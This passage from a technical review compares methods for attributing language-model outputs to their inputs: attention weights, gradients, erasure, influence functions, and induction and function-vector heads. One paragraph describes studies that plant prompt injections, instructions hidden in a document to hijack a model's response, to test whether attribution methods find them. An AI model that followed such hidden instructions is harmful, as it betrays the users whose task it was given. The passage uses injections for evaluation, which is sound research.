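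Random scores have an LDS of 0.31, though random guesses shouldn't correlate with anything. This is probably because the random scores are all positive, so their sum is larger when more regions remain, and the response is also more probable then. If so, a method can raise its LDS just by tracking how many regions remain. Against this baseline, average attention's 0.40 is hardly better than chance, and the gaps between the better methods look small. Top-5 drop is more informative here because random scores get only 0.10.

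Kang and colleagues also replaced the linear formula with a small neural network, which was no more accurate. This suggests that the remaining errors come from the attention weights, not from the formula's simplicity.

### Where attention and influence come apart

Other results from 2026 are less encouraging for attention. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) examines which steps in a chain of thought led to which later steps. Its main method, AttriCoT, deletes each step in turn, records the change in the log probability of every later step, and fits a linear formula to the results. It needs only one pass per deleted step to score every pair of steps.

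They also tried a cheaper method that runs the whole model only once. It sets the attention weights on a step to zero in a single layer, recalculates that layer's output, and passes the result to the final prediction through a shallow network. In one version they trained the shallow network further. To grade each method, they removed its top-ranked steps, up to 20% of the preceding text, and measured the area under the curve of lost log probability. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the areas were:

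| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT | 231 | 217 | 139 | 167 |
| Thought Anchors (masks each step) | 196 | 182 | 123 | 161 |
| Best result from asking a language model | 136 | 154 | 62 | 72 |
| Attention, untrained network | 107 | 87 | 66 | 58 |
| Attention, trained network | 101 | 111 | 62 | 56 |

The attention method recovered about half or less of AttriCoT's area, even though Wei and colleagues reported the best layer they found. Training made the attention method worse for three of the four models.

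This doesn't contradict AT2, which uses the weights of every head in every layer. The method of Wei and colleagues changes the weights in one layer and skips most of the calculation that follows. It probably failed because a step can influence the answer through many layers, and the method changes only one of them. But the result shows that training on top of attention isn't enough if the method covers only a small part of the model.

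Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a case in which the layers with the most attention were the wrong ones to look at. They optimised a single artificial input vector until a model could reproduce a whole text from it word for word. One such vector could store about 1,400 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B. Placing the vector before the original text lowered the model's accuracy at choosing the right ending for a passage from about 62% to 41%. The vector had also become an attention sink, receiving 20% to 60% of the attention in some layers. A possible explanation for the lower accuracy was that the vector drew attention away from the text.

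They tested this explanation with attention knockout. Blocking access to the vector in the first several of the model's 32 layers brought accuracy back to its original level. When they started from the last layer and worked backwards, accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers. The late layers attended most to the vector but contributed almost nothing to the loss of accuracy. Because they blocked the late layers together as well as one at a time, redundancy among those layers can't explain the result. Tarasov and colleagues found the same pattern in two smaller models. The case is extreme, since no ordinary text contains a vector like this one, but averaging attention over layers would have identified the wrong part of the network.

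A much smaller model gives the sharpest contrast. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a two-layer transformer to predict a property of elliptic curves called the rank, which can be 0 or 1 in this dataset. Its input was 128 numbers computed from each curve, one for each whole number from 1 to 128. The values at prime positions largely determine the others. Konda compared one head's attention with the effect of activation patching at each position, where 1 would be full recovery:

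| Position | Patching effect | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | below 0.01 |
| 11 | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but got almost no attention, while position 11 got the most attention in the table but had little effect. Attention was accurate at a coarser level, since 198 of the 200 first-layer heads across 50 separately trained models gave more weight to prime positions than to others.

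The mismatch is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attention weights in the table come from only one of the four heads in the first layer, and another head might attend to position 31. Number theorists also have a formula for estimating the rank from these values, and the weights of the model's most informative neuron follow it almost exactly (rank correlation 0.997). In that formula, position 11 counts slightly more than position 31, even after accounting for the larger values at 31. Patching may therefore be no better than attention at showing how much these two positions matter.

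### Training on removals and grading by removals

LDS favours AT2 for the same reason that it favours ContextCite, so AT2's good score is partly circular. Cohen-Wang and colleagues state that ablations serve as the ground truth for both training and evaluation.

Despite this objection, the experiments show that attention weights can predict the effects of removal on new text. AT2 is fitted without any removals from the texts used to test it, and the version fitted on general instructions isn't fitted on the test datasets either. The result could easily have been negative, since averaged attention often fails to predict these effects.

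The comparison with other methods is less fair because average attention and gradient norm weren't trained on removals. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of using attention weights from the benefit of training. A fairer comparison would also fit coefficients to gradients, for instance one for each layer.

A method can score higher because it matches the grade, and comparing AttriCoT with Thought Anchors gives some idea of how much. Both intervene on one step at a time and use about the same amount of compute. AttriCoT deletes the step and measures the change in log probability, as the grade does. Thought Anchors masks the step and measures how far the whole distribution over next tokens moves. AttriCoT's area was 3% to 19% larger on GSM8K, and the match with the grade could account for much of that. Similarly, AttriBoT grades ContextCite by leave-one-out, but ContextCite estimates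 what a sentence contributes when about half of the others are missing, so the two can differ without either being wrong.

### Tests that don't rely on the same removals

One way to know the cause of a response is to plant it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to hijack the model's response. They kept only the attacks that worked and checked whether ContextCite ranked the planted text first. It did for 90 of 91 attacks on Llama-3-8B, and for 90% of 20 handwritten attacks and 85% of 22 computer-optimised attacks on Phi-3-mini.

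In one of the misses, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town in New York State, apparently because of the planted text. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to discuss that subject even without the attack, so that sentence was probably the cause rather than the planted text. Planted causes are also conspicuous, which makes them easier to find than most. Still, comparing attention and gradients on planted text would be a better test of the two than LDS.

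Another option is to grade a method by whether it helps the model get the right answer. In HotpotQA, each question needs two passages, and the rest are distractors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest and asked the model again, on 4,000 questions. This improved the answers more than pruning with average attention or with a surrogate fitted to 32 removals. But this test doesn't quite measure faithfulness. Pruning by influence keeps the passages that the model used the first time, which helps if the model found the right passages and then got distracted, but not if it relied on the wrong ones. A method that ignored the model and found the relevant passages would help in both cases, so it could score higher despite being less faithful.

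Human judgement measures plausibility, so it has the same weakness. In Liu and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, AttriBoT's shortcuts agreed more closely with the sentences people had marked as important than with the large model's own leave-one-out scores.

It would also help to train with one kind of removal and test with another, for example masking tokens in training and replacing them with other text in testing. Basu and Chakraborty's results suggest that the kind of removal could matter a lot for attention, whose win rate on one task halved when they switched from deletion to replacement.

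Few-shot prompts offer a cleaner test, because a researcher can build the prompt so that one demonstration determines the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note in the ContextCite paper that attributing an answer to demonstrations is a special case of attributing it to context. But the AT2 experiments used documents and reasoning text, and the same coefficients may not work on few-shot prompts. The words of an answer often appear in a document, so heads that attend to those words get large coefficients. In the country-capital prompt, the answer "Lima" doesn't appear. Refitting the coefficients on few-shot prompts might solve that problem, and 64,000 passes over short prompts would take little compute. However, refitting wouldn't account for interactions between demonstrations. AT2 adds up one score per source, which works well when the effects of sources nearly add up, as the effects of sentences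 did in HotpotQA. In the letter task, the "vvv" line determines the rule only in combination with another line.

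## Tests on few-shot prompts: finding the demonstration that settles the task

Ye and colleagues ran this kind of test with much longer prompts than the three-line letter example used so far. A prompt for the same task, which they call add-or-multiply, might look like this with most of the lines left out:

```
cc → cccc
mm → mmmm
…
ppp → ppppp
dd → dddd
k →
```

Only the "ppp" line rules out doubling, so the answer is "kkk" and not "kk". If the model learned the rule from the prompt, a good attribution method should rank that line at or near the top.

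### Six tasks and six models

Five of the tasks follow this pattern, and associative recall is a simpler control. Words in square brackets are placeholders for many words of that kind.

| Task | Rules that fit most demonstrations | Disambiguating demonstration | Test item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | Give the third letter, or give the odd letter out | k i k k → k (or i) | o o o p |
| Add-or-multiply | Add two letters, or double them | vvv → vvvvv (or vvvvvv) | i |
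| Verb-object | True if the verb is "like", or True if the object is a city | like [animal] → True (or False) | love [city] |
| Tense-article | True if the verb ends in "-ing", or True if the first word is "The" | A [noun] [verb]-ing → True (or False) | The [noun] [past-tense verb] |
| Pos-title | True if there is an adjective, or True if the sentence is in title case | The [noun] was [adjective] → True (or False) | The [Noun] Was [Noun] |
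| Associative recall | None: look up a value given earlier | g → 3 | g |

Each task has 360 questions, and in the five ambiguous tasks each rule is correct half the time. The prompts contain 10, 50 or 100 demonstrations. The disambiguating demonstration is equally likely to appear at any position except the first. If it came first, the second line would settle the rule for a model that reads from left to right.

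Ye and colleagues tested Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral-7B. If a model ignores the disambiguating demonstration, an attribution method shouldn't lose marks for ranking it low. They therefore fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each task, with 1,200 training prompts made from words that didn't appear in the test. (The exception was Gemma-2-27B on associative recall, which it could already do.)

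An earlier version of the paper, *Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process Elicited in In-Context Learning?* (2024), gives the results of this training for five of the models. With demonstrations, accuracy was at least 97% in 28 of the 30 combinations of model and task. Without them, accuracy was at or below chance, so the models hadn't just memorised a way to guess the answers. Ye and colleagues dropped the questions that a model still got wrong.

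They compared input erasure, which masks one whole demonstration at a time, with gradient norm, gradient times input and integrated gradients. All but integrated gradients were contrastive, with the answer under the wrong rule as the foil. Of the three simple baselines, one summed attention weights and another picked the demonstration whose spelling was closest to the test item and its answer. The third, self-answer, gave the model the correct answer and asked it to name the most helpful demonstration.

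Top-1 accuracy is the share of prompts on which a method ranks the disambiguating demonstration first, and top-2 accuracy is the share on which it ranks that demonstration first or second. Ye and colleagues report top-2 accuracy because the disambiguating demonstration settles the rule only in comparison with another one. With ten demonstrations, random guessing would give 10% top-1 and 20% top-2 accuracy.

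### Results with ten demonstrations

Erasure was generally the most accurate method. For Gemma-2-2B on add-or-multiply, it ranked the disambiguating demonstration first 92.2% of the time. Gradient norm came next in most tasks, and its lead was clearest in top-2 accuracy. Researchers proposed gradient times input and integrated gradients as improvements on gradient norm, but neither showed a substantial advantage over it. Integrated gradients was the least accurate gradient method on all six tasks.

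Attention weights generally did poorly. The spelling baseline was fairly strong, though gradient norm often beat it. Every method struggled on verb-object, tense-article and pos-title. Some methods often failed even on associative recall, where the model only has to find a matching line and copy its value.

For gradient times input, Ye and colleagues suggest that the length of a token's embedding mostly reflects properties such as how common the word is, which doesn't help when the prompt consists of letters, digits and random words.

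They explain the integrated gradients result by the path from the baseline to the prompt. For a single word such as "excellent", the path might pass near "okay", "decent" and "good", which vary in the relevant way. A point halfway to a whole few-shot prompt may no longer represent the same task, so a gradient there may not describe how the model solves it. The lack of a foil probably isn't the cause, since the other gradient methods gave much the same results without one.

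They also checked whether the baseline was at fault. The main experiments used all-zero embeddings, so on Gemma-2-2B they tried padding tokens instead, which Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, describes as a model-specific way to represent "no information". Zero embeddings gave more accurate results on all six tasks, though a third kind of baseline might do better than both.

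The test would be circular if the comparison prompt only replaced the disambiguating demonstration with an ambiguous one, such as "like [city] → True" in place of "like [animal] → True". Tokens shared by both prompts score zero, so the replaced line would get all the credit, whatever the model did with it.

### Why removal can miss the right demonstration

Ye and colleagues expected erasure to do well, because removing the disambiguating demonstration should make the question impossible to answer reliably. To find out why it often failed, they removed that demonstration and checked how often Gemma-2-2B still gave the right answer. The table separates questions by whether the correct rule was the one the model tended to follow anyway:

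| Task | Still right, preferred rule correct | Still right, other rule correct | Erasure top-1 | Erasure top-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-distinct | 98.0% | 0.5% | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| Add-or-multiply | 65.5% | 34.5% | 92.2% | 93.1% |
| Verb-object | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| Tense-article | 98.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Pos-title | 68.5% | 31.5% | 51.1% | 59.0% |

When nothing in a verb-object prompt settled the rule, the model always went by the verb. This default was correct for half of the questions, so removing the disambiguating demonstration changed nothing and erasure could not identify it. Erasure could identify the demonstration in the other half, where removing it reversed the answer. This explains erasure's top-1 accuracy of about 50%.

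If erasure had ranked the demonstrations at random in the half where the default was correct, it would have scored 55%. It scored 50% or 51% on three of the tasks, so it probably ranked the disambiguating demonstration first less often than chance in that half. Removing some other line must have lowered the probability of the answer more.

The default rule doesn't fully explain the pos-title result, though. The model's preference was about as weak on pos-title as on add-or-multiply (68.5% against 65.5%), yet erasure found the right line 51.1% of the time on pos-title and 92.2% on add-or-multiply. The preference percentages count only the model's top answers and don't measure its confidence in them. On add-or-multiply, the model may have been unsure of each answer, so that erasing the right line lowered the answer's probability even when the answer stayed the same. On pos-title, it may have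 been confident each time, but in a different rule from one prompt to the next. Checking the answer probabilities would settle this.

Using log-odds instead of probabilities wouldn't fix the problem. Erasure compares every shortened prompt with the same full prompt, so any measure that rises with the probability ranks the demonstrations in the same order.

The models read the disambiguating demonstration even when their default rule is correct. Each rule is correct in half of the questions, and the models answered nearly all of them correctly, which they couldn't have done if they ignored the one line that distinguishes the rules. When the default is correct, the answer is therefore overdetermined, since the line and the default each lead to it. This is like the article about Lima, except that here the model's prior knowledge is a preference for a rule, not a fact.

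Changing the line's answer from True to False, instead of removing the line, should reveal the effect, because the prompt would then support the other rule. The ambiguous lines can't be changed in a comparable way, because a different answer would fit neither rule.

### Larger models, longer prompts and the model's own account

Gradient methods tended to become less accurate as models grew, while self-answer became more accurate, especially on linear-or-distinct and associative recall. So a method that works on a small model may not work on a large one from the same family.

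The pattern reversed with longer prompts. Gradient methods kept their accuracy or improved from 10 to 100 demonstrations, even though the top-1 accuracy of random guessing falls from 10% to 1%. The earlier version of the paper gives correlations between prompt length and accuracy for four models on all six tasks. For self-answer, the correlation was negative in all 24 cases. It was positive in 16 cases for gradient norm but only 10 for gradient times input, so the gradient methods differed from one another. Each correlation is based on three prompt lengths, so its sign is more informative than its size.

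One possible reason gradient norm holds up is that the ambiguous demonstrations are interchangeable. Each probably matters less when there are 99 of them than when there are nine, while still only one demonstration rules out the wrong rule.

Self-answer's improvement with model size is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems. A capable model can identify the most informative demonstration by rereading the prompt, without access to how it reached its answer. This choice would still be scored as correct, because the prompt's design determines the correct demonstration. Self-answer could score 100% by always naming the disambiguating demonstration, even on questions where the model's default would have produced the same answer without it.

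### What the design favours

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is biased towards erasure. They define the disambiguating demonstration as the one whose removal leaves the rule ambiguous. Erasure also removes one demonstration at a time, but measures the effect on the model's output, so it should find the same demonstration unless the model departs from the logic of the prompt. Its lead over the other methods is therefore unsurprising, and its failures are more interesting.

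The attention baseline is crude because it weights all heads equally. The result shows that attention averaged this way is a poor guide to few-shot prompts, but some heads may still point to the right line. AT2's learned coefficients did much better than average attention on documents, and they might do so here too.

Summing token scores could also favour longer demonstrations, because attention weights and gradient norms are never negative. "vvv → vvvvv" has eight letters, while each ambiguous line has six. Ye and colleagues checked this by taking each demonstration's highest token score instead of the sum, and by averaging its embeddings into one vector before computing the score. Both gave results similar to summing, except for gradient times input on pos-title.

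Their checks don't rule out another shortcut, which is to give high scores to any unusual line. In the five ambiguous tasks, the disambiguating demonstration is also the most unusual line, so a method that did this would appear to trace the model's reasoning. In the add-or-multiply prompt, for example, adding two letters and doubling agree only when there are two letters to start with, so the disambiguating line is the only one with a different number of letters on the left. The spelling baseline doesn't test for this shortcut because it measures similarity to the test item. A better control would add an unusual line that doesn't disambiguate the task, such as one in capital letters.

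Accuracy also varied with the position of the disambiguating demonstration. On Gemma-2-2B, erasure and gradient norm were more accurate on verb-object when it came early, and integrated gradients was more accurate on associative recall when it came late. Across the models, every method except gradient times input favoured lines near the beginning or end of the prompt on some tasks. Because Ye and colleagues spread the disambiguating demonstration evenly over positions, this bias lowers the scores without favouring any one method.

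The tasks are synthetic and the models date from 2023 and 2024. Ye and colleagues found similar trends in the models before fine-tuning, though accuracy was lower on the three hardest tasks. Results may differ for chat models, since *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* found that simple attribution methods worked well on models fine-tuned for a task but generally less well on models trained to follow instructions. Some newer tests also leave out integrated gradients because it is computationally demanding. Basu and Chakraborty, for example, omitted it for models of 7 billion parameters or more because it needed too much memory.

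### When the model reasons before it answers

Ye and colleagues ran one test with written reasoning, on an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-27B. They rewrote add-or-multiply with numbers, so that most lines looked like "saw, 2 → saw, 4". The disambiguating one was "which, 1 → which, 3", and the test item was "I, 3". The model worked through the problem step by step, and they then computed the scores for the final answer:

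| Method | Top-1 | Top-2 | Share of the score given to the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 11.3% | 17.4% | 82.1% |
| Gradient norm | 12.4% | 37.6% | 35.4% |
| Gradient times input | 14.9% | 29.8% | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9% | 22.7% | 42.9% |

Every method's top-1 accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing. Gradient norm still had the best top-2 accuracy, while erasure was slightly below chance.

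Mediation analysis suggests why erasure gives most of the score to the model's written reasoning. The reasoning is a mediator, because the demonstrations affect the answer through it. Masking a demonstration while leaving the reasoning in place therefore measures only the demonstration's direct effect. If the model has already written that the rule is to add two, it no longer needs the demonstration that taught it the rule, so the high score for the reasoning is correct.

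Measuring the total effect would require removing the demonstration before the model starts to reason and having the model write its reasoning again, ideally many times, as Macar and colleagues did for passages of reasoning. This test is more relevant for the many current models that reason before they answer, but it takes more computation because every removal requires several new responses instead of one forward pass.

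### Are integrated gradients faithful after all?

Datta, Wang and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in the 2025 workshop paper *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*. They found that integrated gradients reliably captures the influence of individual demonstrations on a model's predictions. Later demonstrations generally received higher scores, which matched results from methods that don't use gradients. They also examined which prompt formats suit the method best.

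The two papers ask different things of the method. Ye and colleagues ask whether it ranks one particular line at the top. Capturing the influence of each demonstration is a broader requirement, and a method can meet it fairly well while getting the top of the ranking wrong. With invented numbers for five demonstrations:

```
effect of removal:      0.02   0.05   0.10   0.30   0.35
integrated gradients:   0.03   0.06   0.12   0.33   0.31
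rank correlation 0.9, but the top demonstration is wrong
```

Position may account for more of the gap. If later demonstrations have more influence, a method that mostly tracks position will agree well with their measured influence. But it would gain almost nothing in Ye and colleagues' test, where always choosing the last of ten lines would be right one time in nine.

Default rules could also make a faithful method look bad, because a correctly low score for a demonstration the model didn't need counts as a mistake. But this can't be the whole explanation. On add-or-multiply, removing the disambiguating demonstration nearly always had the largest effect on Gemma-2-2B, so a method that reliably captured influence should have found it. Integrated gradients was still the least accurate gradient method on that task.

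The results are therefore compatible only if the reliability of integrated gradients depends on the kind of prompt. This seems plausible because Datta and colleagues found that format matters, and Ye and colleagues' prompts are unusual. The method may be adequate for estimating how influence is spread over ordinary demonstrations but unreliable for picking out a single decisive one. Running both tests on the same prompts and models would show whether this is right.

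### Treating demonstrations as training data

An older line of work builds on the resemblance between demonstrations and training data. It draws on influence functions from statistics, which estimate how a trained model's error on a test example would change if one training example counted for slightly more. They can't be applied directly to few-shot prompts, because demonstrations don't change the model's weights. *DETAIL* (2024) gets around this by assuming that a transformer behaves as though it were fitting a small regression to the demonstrations as it processes them, which earlier theoretical work had shown to be possible.

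The method works as follows:

1. Run the model once on the prompt. For each demonstration, take the internal vector $m_i$ at the last token before the label, from a middle layer.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the labels $y_i$ from these vectors, with a penalty on large weights. Call the fitted weights $\beta$ and the loss on one example $L$.
3. Score each demonstration with

$$\text{influence}_i = \nabla_\beta L_{\text{test}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\beta L_i$$

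where $H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the loss over the demonstrations.

A demonstration gets a positive score if fitting it better would also reduce the error on the test item. Suppose that there are three demonstrations, that every internal vector is just the number 1, and that the labels are 1, 1 and −1. The correct label for the test item is 1. Without the penalty, the regression settles on the average label, $\beta = 1/3$, and $H = 2$:

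```
                   slope of the loss           influence
label  1 (twice)   2 × (1/3 − 1) = −1.33       −1.33 × −1.33 / 2 =  0.89
label −1           2 × (1/3 + 1) =  2.67       −1.33 ×  2.67 / 2 = −1.78
test item          2 × (1/3 − 1) = −1.33
```

The two demonstrations with the correct label get equal positive scores, and the mislabelled one gets a negative score. This method needs only one run of the language model and some matrix arithmetic, whereas leave-one-out needs a separate run for each demonstration. Compressing the internal vectors to 1,000 numbers or fewer made the calculation about ten times faster on a typical 7-billion-parameter model. The vectors also depend on each demonstration's position in the prompt, so the order of the demonstrations can affect their scores.

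The first test used a small transformer trained to match images of handwritten digits with letters. It saw nine labelled images and had to label a tenth. Removing the demonstrations with the highest scores lowered accuracy faster than removing those with the lowest scores. The paper then applied the method to language models such as Vicuna-7B, replacing the labels with meaningless letters so that the models had to learn what the labels meant from the prompt. The method can be used to spot mislabelled demonstrations and to select or reorder demonstrations. Scores computed on an open model also helped improve prompts for ChatGPT.

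That last result shows that the scores are useful, but it also suggests that they measure something general about a demonstration's quality. If they transfer between models, they can't depend much on how one model reached its answer. The formula uses the test item's correct label, so it measures whether a demonstration helps the model answer correctly, not whether it influenced a wrong answer. The scores measure influence on a regression that stands in for the language model. Add-or-multiply would be difficult for this method because the task's answers are strings of letters rather than a handful of classes that a regression can predict.

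### Attention to examples with scores attached

Evidence from newer models is more favourable to attention, though it comes from a different kind of prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, gave models eight of their own earlier outputs for the same input, each followed by a score, and asked for a better one. These examples are not demonstrations in the usual sense, since they all respond to a single input. Kaneko and Baldwin measured how much attention the newly generated tokens paid to each example, and computed the rank correlation between that attention and the example's score:

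| Model | Average over all layers and heads | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.31 | 0.54 (layer 25 of 32) |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.43 | 0.71 (layer 68 of 80) |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.30 | 0.49 (layer 22 of 32) |
| Olmo-3-32B | 0.39 | 0.65 (layer 52 of 64) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.29 | 0.46 (layer 29 of 36) |

As with AT2, averaging over the whole model hides a stronger signal in part of it. The best-layer figures are somewhat inflated, because the highest of 32 or more correlations is likely to be high partly by chance.

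The order of the examples may also have affected the correlation. Kaneko and Baldwin listed them from the lowest score to the highest, so the best example was closest to the new text, and attention often favours recent tokens. But on a reading comprehension task, the correlation fell to 0.04 when they showed the examples without scores. If the order stayed the same in that control, position alone can't explain the original correlation.

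Kaneko and Baldwin measured influence separately, as the change in the log probability of each example's output once the examples were in the prompt. For Llama-3-8B on the reading task, this change had a correlation of 0.58 with the score, while attention had a correlation of 0.31 with the score. Given these two values, the correlation between attention and influence could be anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.95.

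The models also had an easier job than in Ye and colleagues' test, because the scores are written in the prompt and a head can attend to good examples by reading the numbers. In theirs, the model can only tell that "ppp → ppppp" is important by comparing it with another line. Heads that follow written scores might therefore not help find a disambiguating demonstration.

Kaneko and Baldwin went beyond correlations by intervening on the heads that followed the scores most closely. Halving these heads' output weakened the link between an example's score and the change in its probability by 31% to 42%, and multiplying their output by 1.5 strengthened it by 15% to 23%. The same changes to randomly chosen heads from similar layers had an effect of less than 5%.

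## Which attention heads matter for few-shot prompts: attention patterns against causal effects

Kaneko and Baldwin chose heads by what the heads attended to, then scaled their output to check that they mattered. Most researchers studying few-shot prompts find important heads with one of two scores. The induction score measures where a head attends, and the function vector (FV) score measures how the answer changes when a researcher replaces the head's output. The two scores mostly pick out different heads, and researchers have disagreed about which heads matter.

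### The two scores

An induction head continues repeated sequences. When a token appears for the second time, the head attends to the token that followed it the first time, which makes the model more likely to repeat that token. To test for this, researchers use random tokens, because a head can't then rely on meaning or grammar. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, take 50 random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_{50}$ and repeat them as $r'_1, \dots, r'_{50}$. A head's score is

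$$S_I = a(r'_1, r_2) + a(r'_2, r_3) + \dots + a(r'_{50}, r'_1)$$

Here $a(x, y)$ stands for the share of its attention that the head gives to token $y$ when it reads from the position of token $x$. The last term uses $r'_1$ because that is the token right after $r_{50}$. Dividing by the total attention weight gives a number between 0 and 1, which they average over 1,000 sequences. With three tokens and invented weights:

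```
sequence:  dog  red  run  dog  red  run
second "dog" reads the first "red":    0.9
second "red" reads the first "run":    0.8
second "run" reads the second "dog":   0.7
score = (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.8
```

The FV score comes from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, in which Todd and colleagues (2023) used a form of activation patching. For one head and the country-capital task, it works as follows:

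1. Run the model on many intact few-shot prompts $P_t$ for the task, and average the head's output $a$ at the final position:

$$\bar a^{\,t} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a(p)$$

2. Take a prompt and shuffle its answers, for example to "France → Cairo", "Japan → Paris" and "Egypt → Tokyo". Call the result $\tilde p$.
3. Run the model on $\tilde p$ and record the probability $f(\tilde p)[y]$ of the right answer $y$, here Lima.
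4. Run it on $\tilde p$ again with the head's output replaced by the average, and take the difference:

$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

If the probability of Lima rises from 0.20 to 0.26, the head scores 0.06 on this prompt. The final score is the average over many prompts and tasks.

The intact prompts averaged in step 1 all have different test items, so information about any one country mostly averages out, while information about the task remains. The shuffled prompt still shows that the answers are capitals, so a head that only encodes "name a capital" would add little when patched in. The score therefore favours heads that carry the relation between countries and capitals.

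### What a function vector does

Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads to get one vector per task, the function vector:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}$$

The set $\mathcal{A}$ contained 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They added the vector to the residual stream at the final position, about a third of the way through the layers, and averaged accuracy over six tasks:

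| Prompt | GPT-J | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled answers | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| Shuffled answers, with function vector | 90.8% | 96.5% |
| No demonstrations | 5.5% | 8.2% |
| No demonstrations, with function vector | 57.5% | 83.8% |

They used only test items that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so these figures show how much of an existing ability the vector can restore. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

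Adding the vector in a late layer had much less effect. This suggests that the vector triggers later layers to compute the answer rather than containing the answer itself.

### Twelve models and two rankings

The top FV heads attend to the demonstrations' answers, which looks like induction, but Todd and colleagues noted that not all of these heads behave like induction heads on other texts with repeated tokens.

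Yin and Steinhardt compared the two scores in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four sizes of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They used 45 tasks in total and took the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five.

These percentages describe very few heads. Two percent of Pythia 6.9B's 1,024 heads is about 20, so an overlap of 5% is one head. In the smallest Pythia model, which has 48 heads, the top 2% is a single head. But an overlap near zero is about what chance would give, so the same heads don't strongly tend to top both rankings.

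FV and induction scores are still correlated. In most models, the top FV heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores, and the top induction heads were similarly high on FV scores. FV heads tended to be in slightly deeper layers than induction heads.

The way heads develop during training may explain the correlation. In the Pythia models, strong induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while FV heads appeared after about 16,000. Many heads that ended up as FV heads had high induction scores early in training, which then declined as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They suspect that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more complex FV mechanism. They also consider whether FV heads combine induction with something else, but this fits poorly with the finding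 that removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot.

### Removing one kind and sparing the other

To find out which heads the models rely on, Yin and Steinhardt removed between 1% and 20% of heads, starting with those that had the highest FV scores or the highest induction scores. They replaced each removed head's output with its average over the task prompts, then measured accuracy on prompts with ten demonstrations. Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but removing FV heads reduced it most. The gap between FV and induction heads was larger in larger models.

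Because induction and FV scores are correlated, some of the damage from removing induction heads could come from heads that are also FV heads. A second test therefore spared the top 2% of heads by FV score when removing induction heads, and the top 2% by induction score when removing FV heads. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as much damage as removing random ones, while removing FV heads still lowered accuracy a lot. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

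The exclusion test separates only the strongest heads of each kind. An FV head at the 93rd percentile of induction scores is outside the top 2%, so it is still removed with the other FV heads. Yin and Steinhardt's result therefore supports only the claim that large models can do without most high-induction heads as long as they keep their best FV heads. It doesn't show that attending to what followed earlier tokens is useless, since many FV heads also do this to some extent.

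The ranking of heads also depends on the metric. Some earlier researchers had measured learning from context as the token-loss difference, which is the model's average loss (its error in predicting the next token) at the 50th token of a text minus its loss at the 500th. It is large if the model predicts much better after seeing more text. Yin and Steinhardt computed this on 10,000 ordinary texts and found the opposite ranking in models with more than 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads affected the token-loss difference more than removing FV heads did, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. This makes sense because ordinary texts repeat names and phrases, which an induction head can copy, while a few-shot prompt for capitals rarely contains the answer.

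### The case for induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, reached a different conclusion with Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They gave the models sequences labelled "Foo" or "Bar". The repetition task labelled four-letter patterns such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random letters as "Bar". A word task labelled a fruit and an animal as "Foo", and a piece of furniture and a profession as "Bar".

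They removed the 1% of heads with the highest scores on an induction test much like the one above. In a separate experiment, they kept those heads but used attention knockout to block only the induction pattern, so that a token couldn't attend to whatever had followed similar tokens. With ten demonstrations, accuracy was:

| Model and task | Intact | Heads removed | Only the pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
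|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 65.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4% | 96.2% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, repetition | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.1% | 86.9% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6% | 90.0% | 88.2% | 94.6% |

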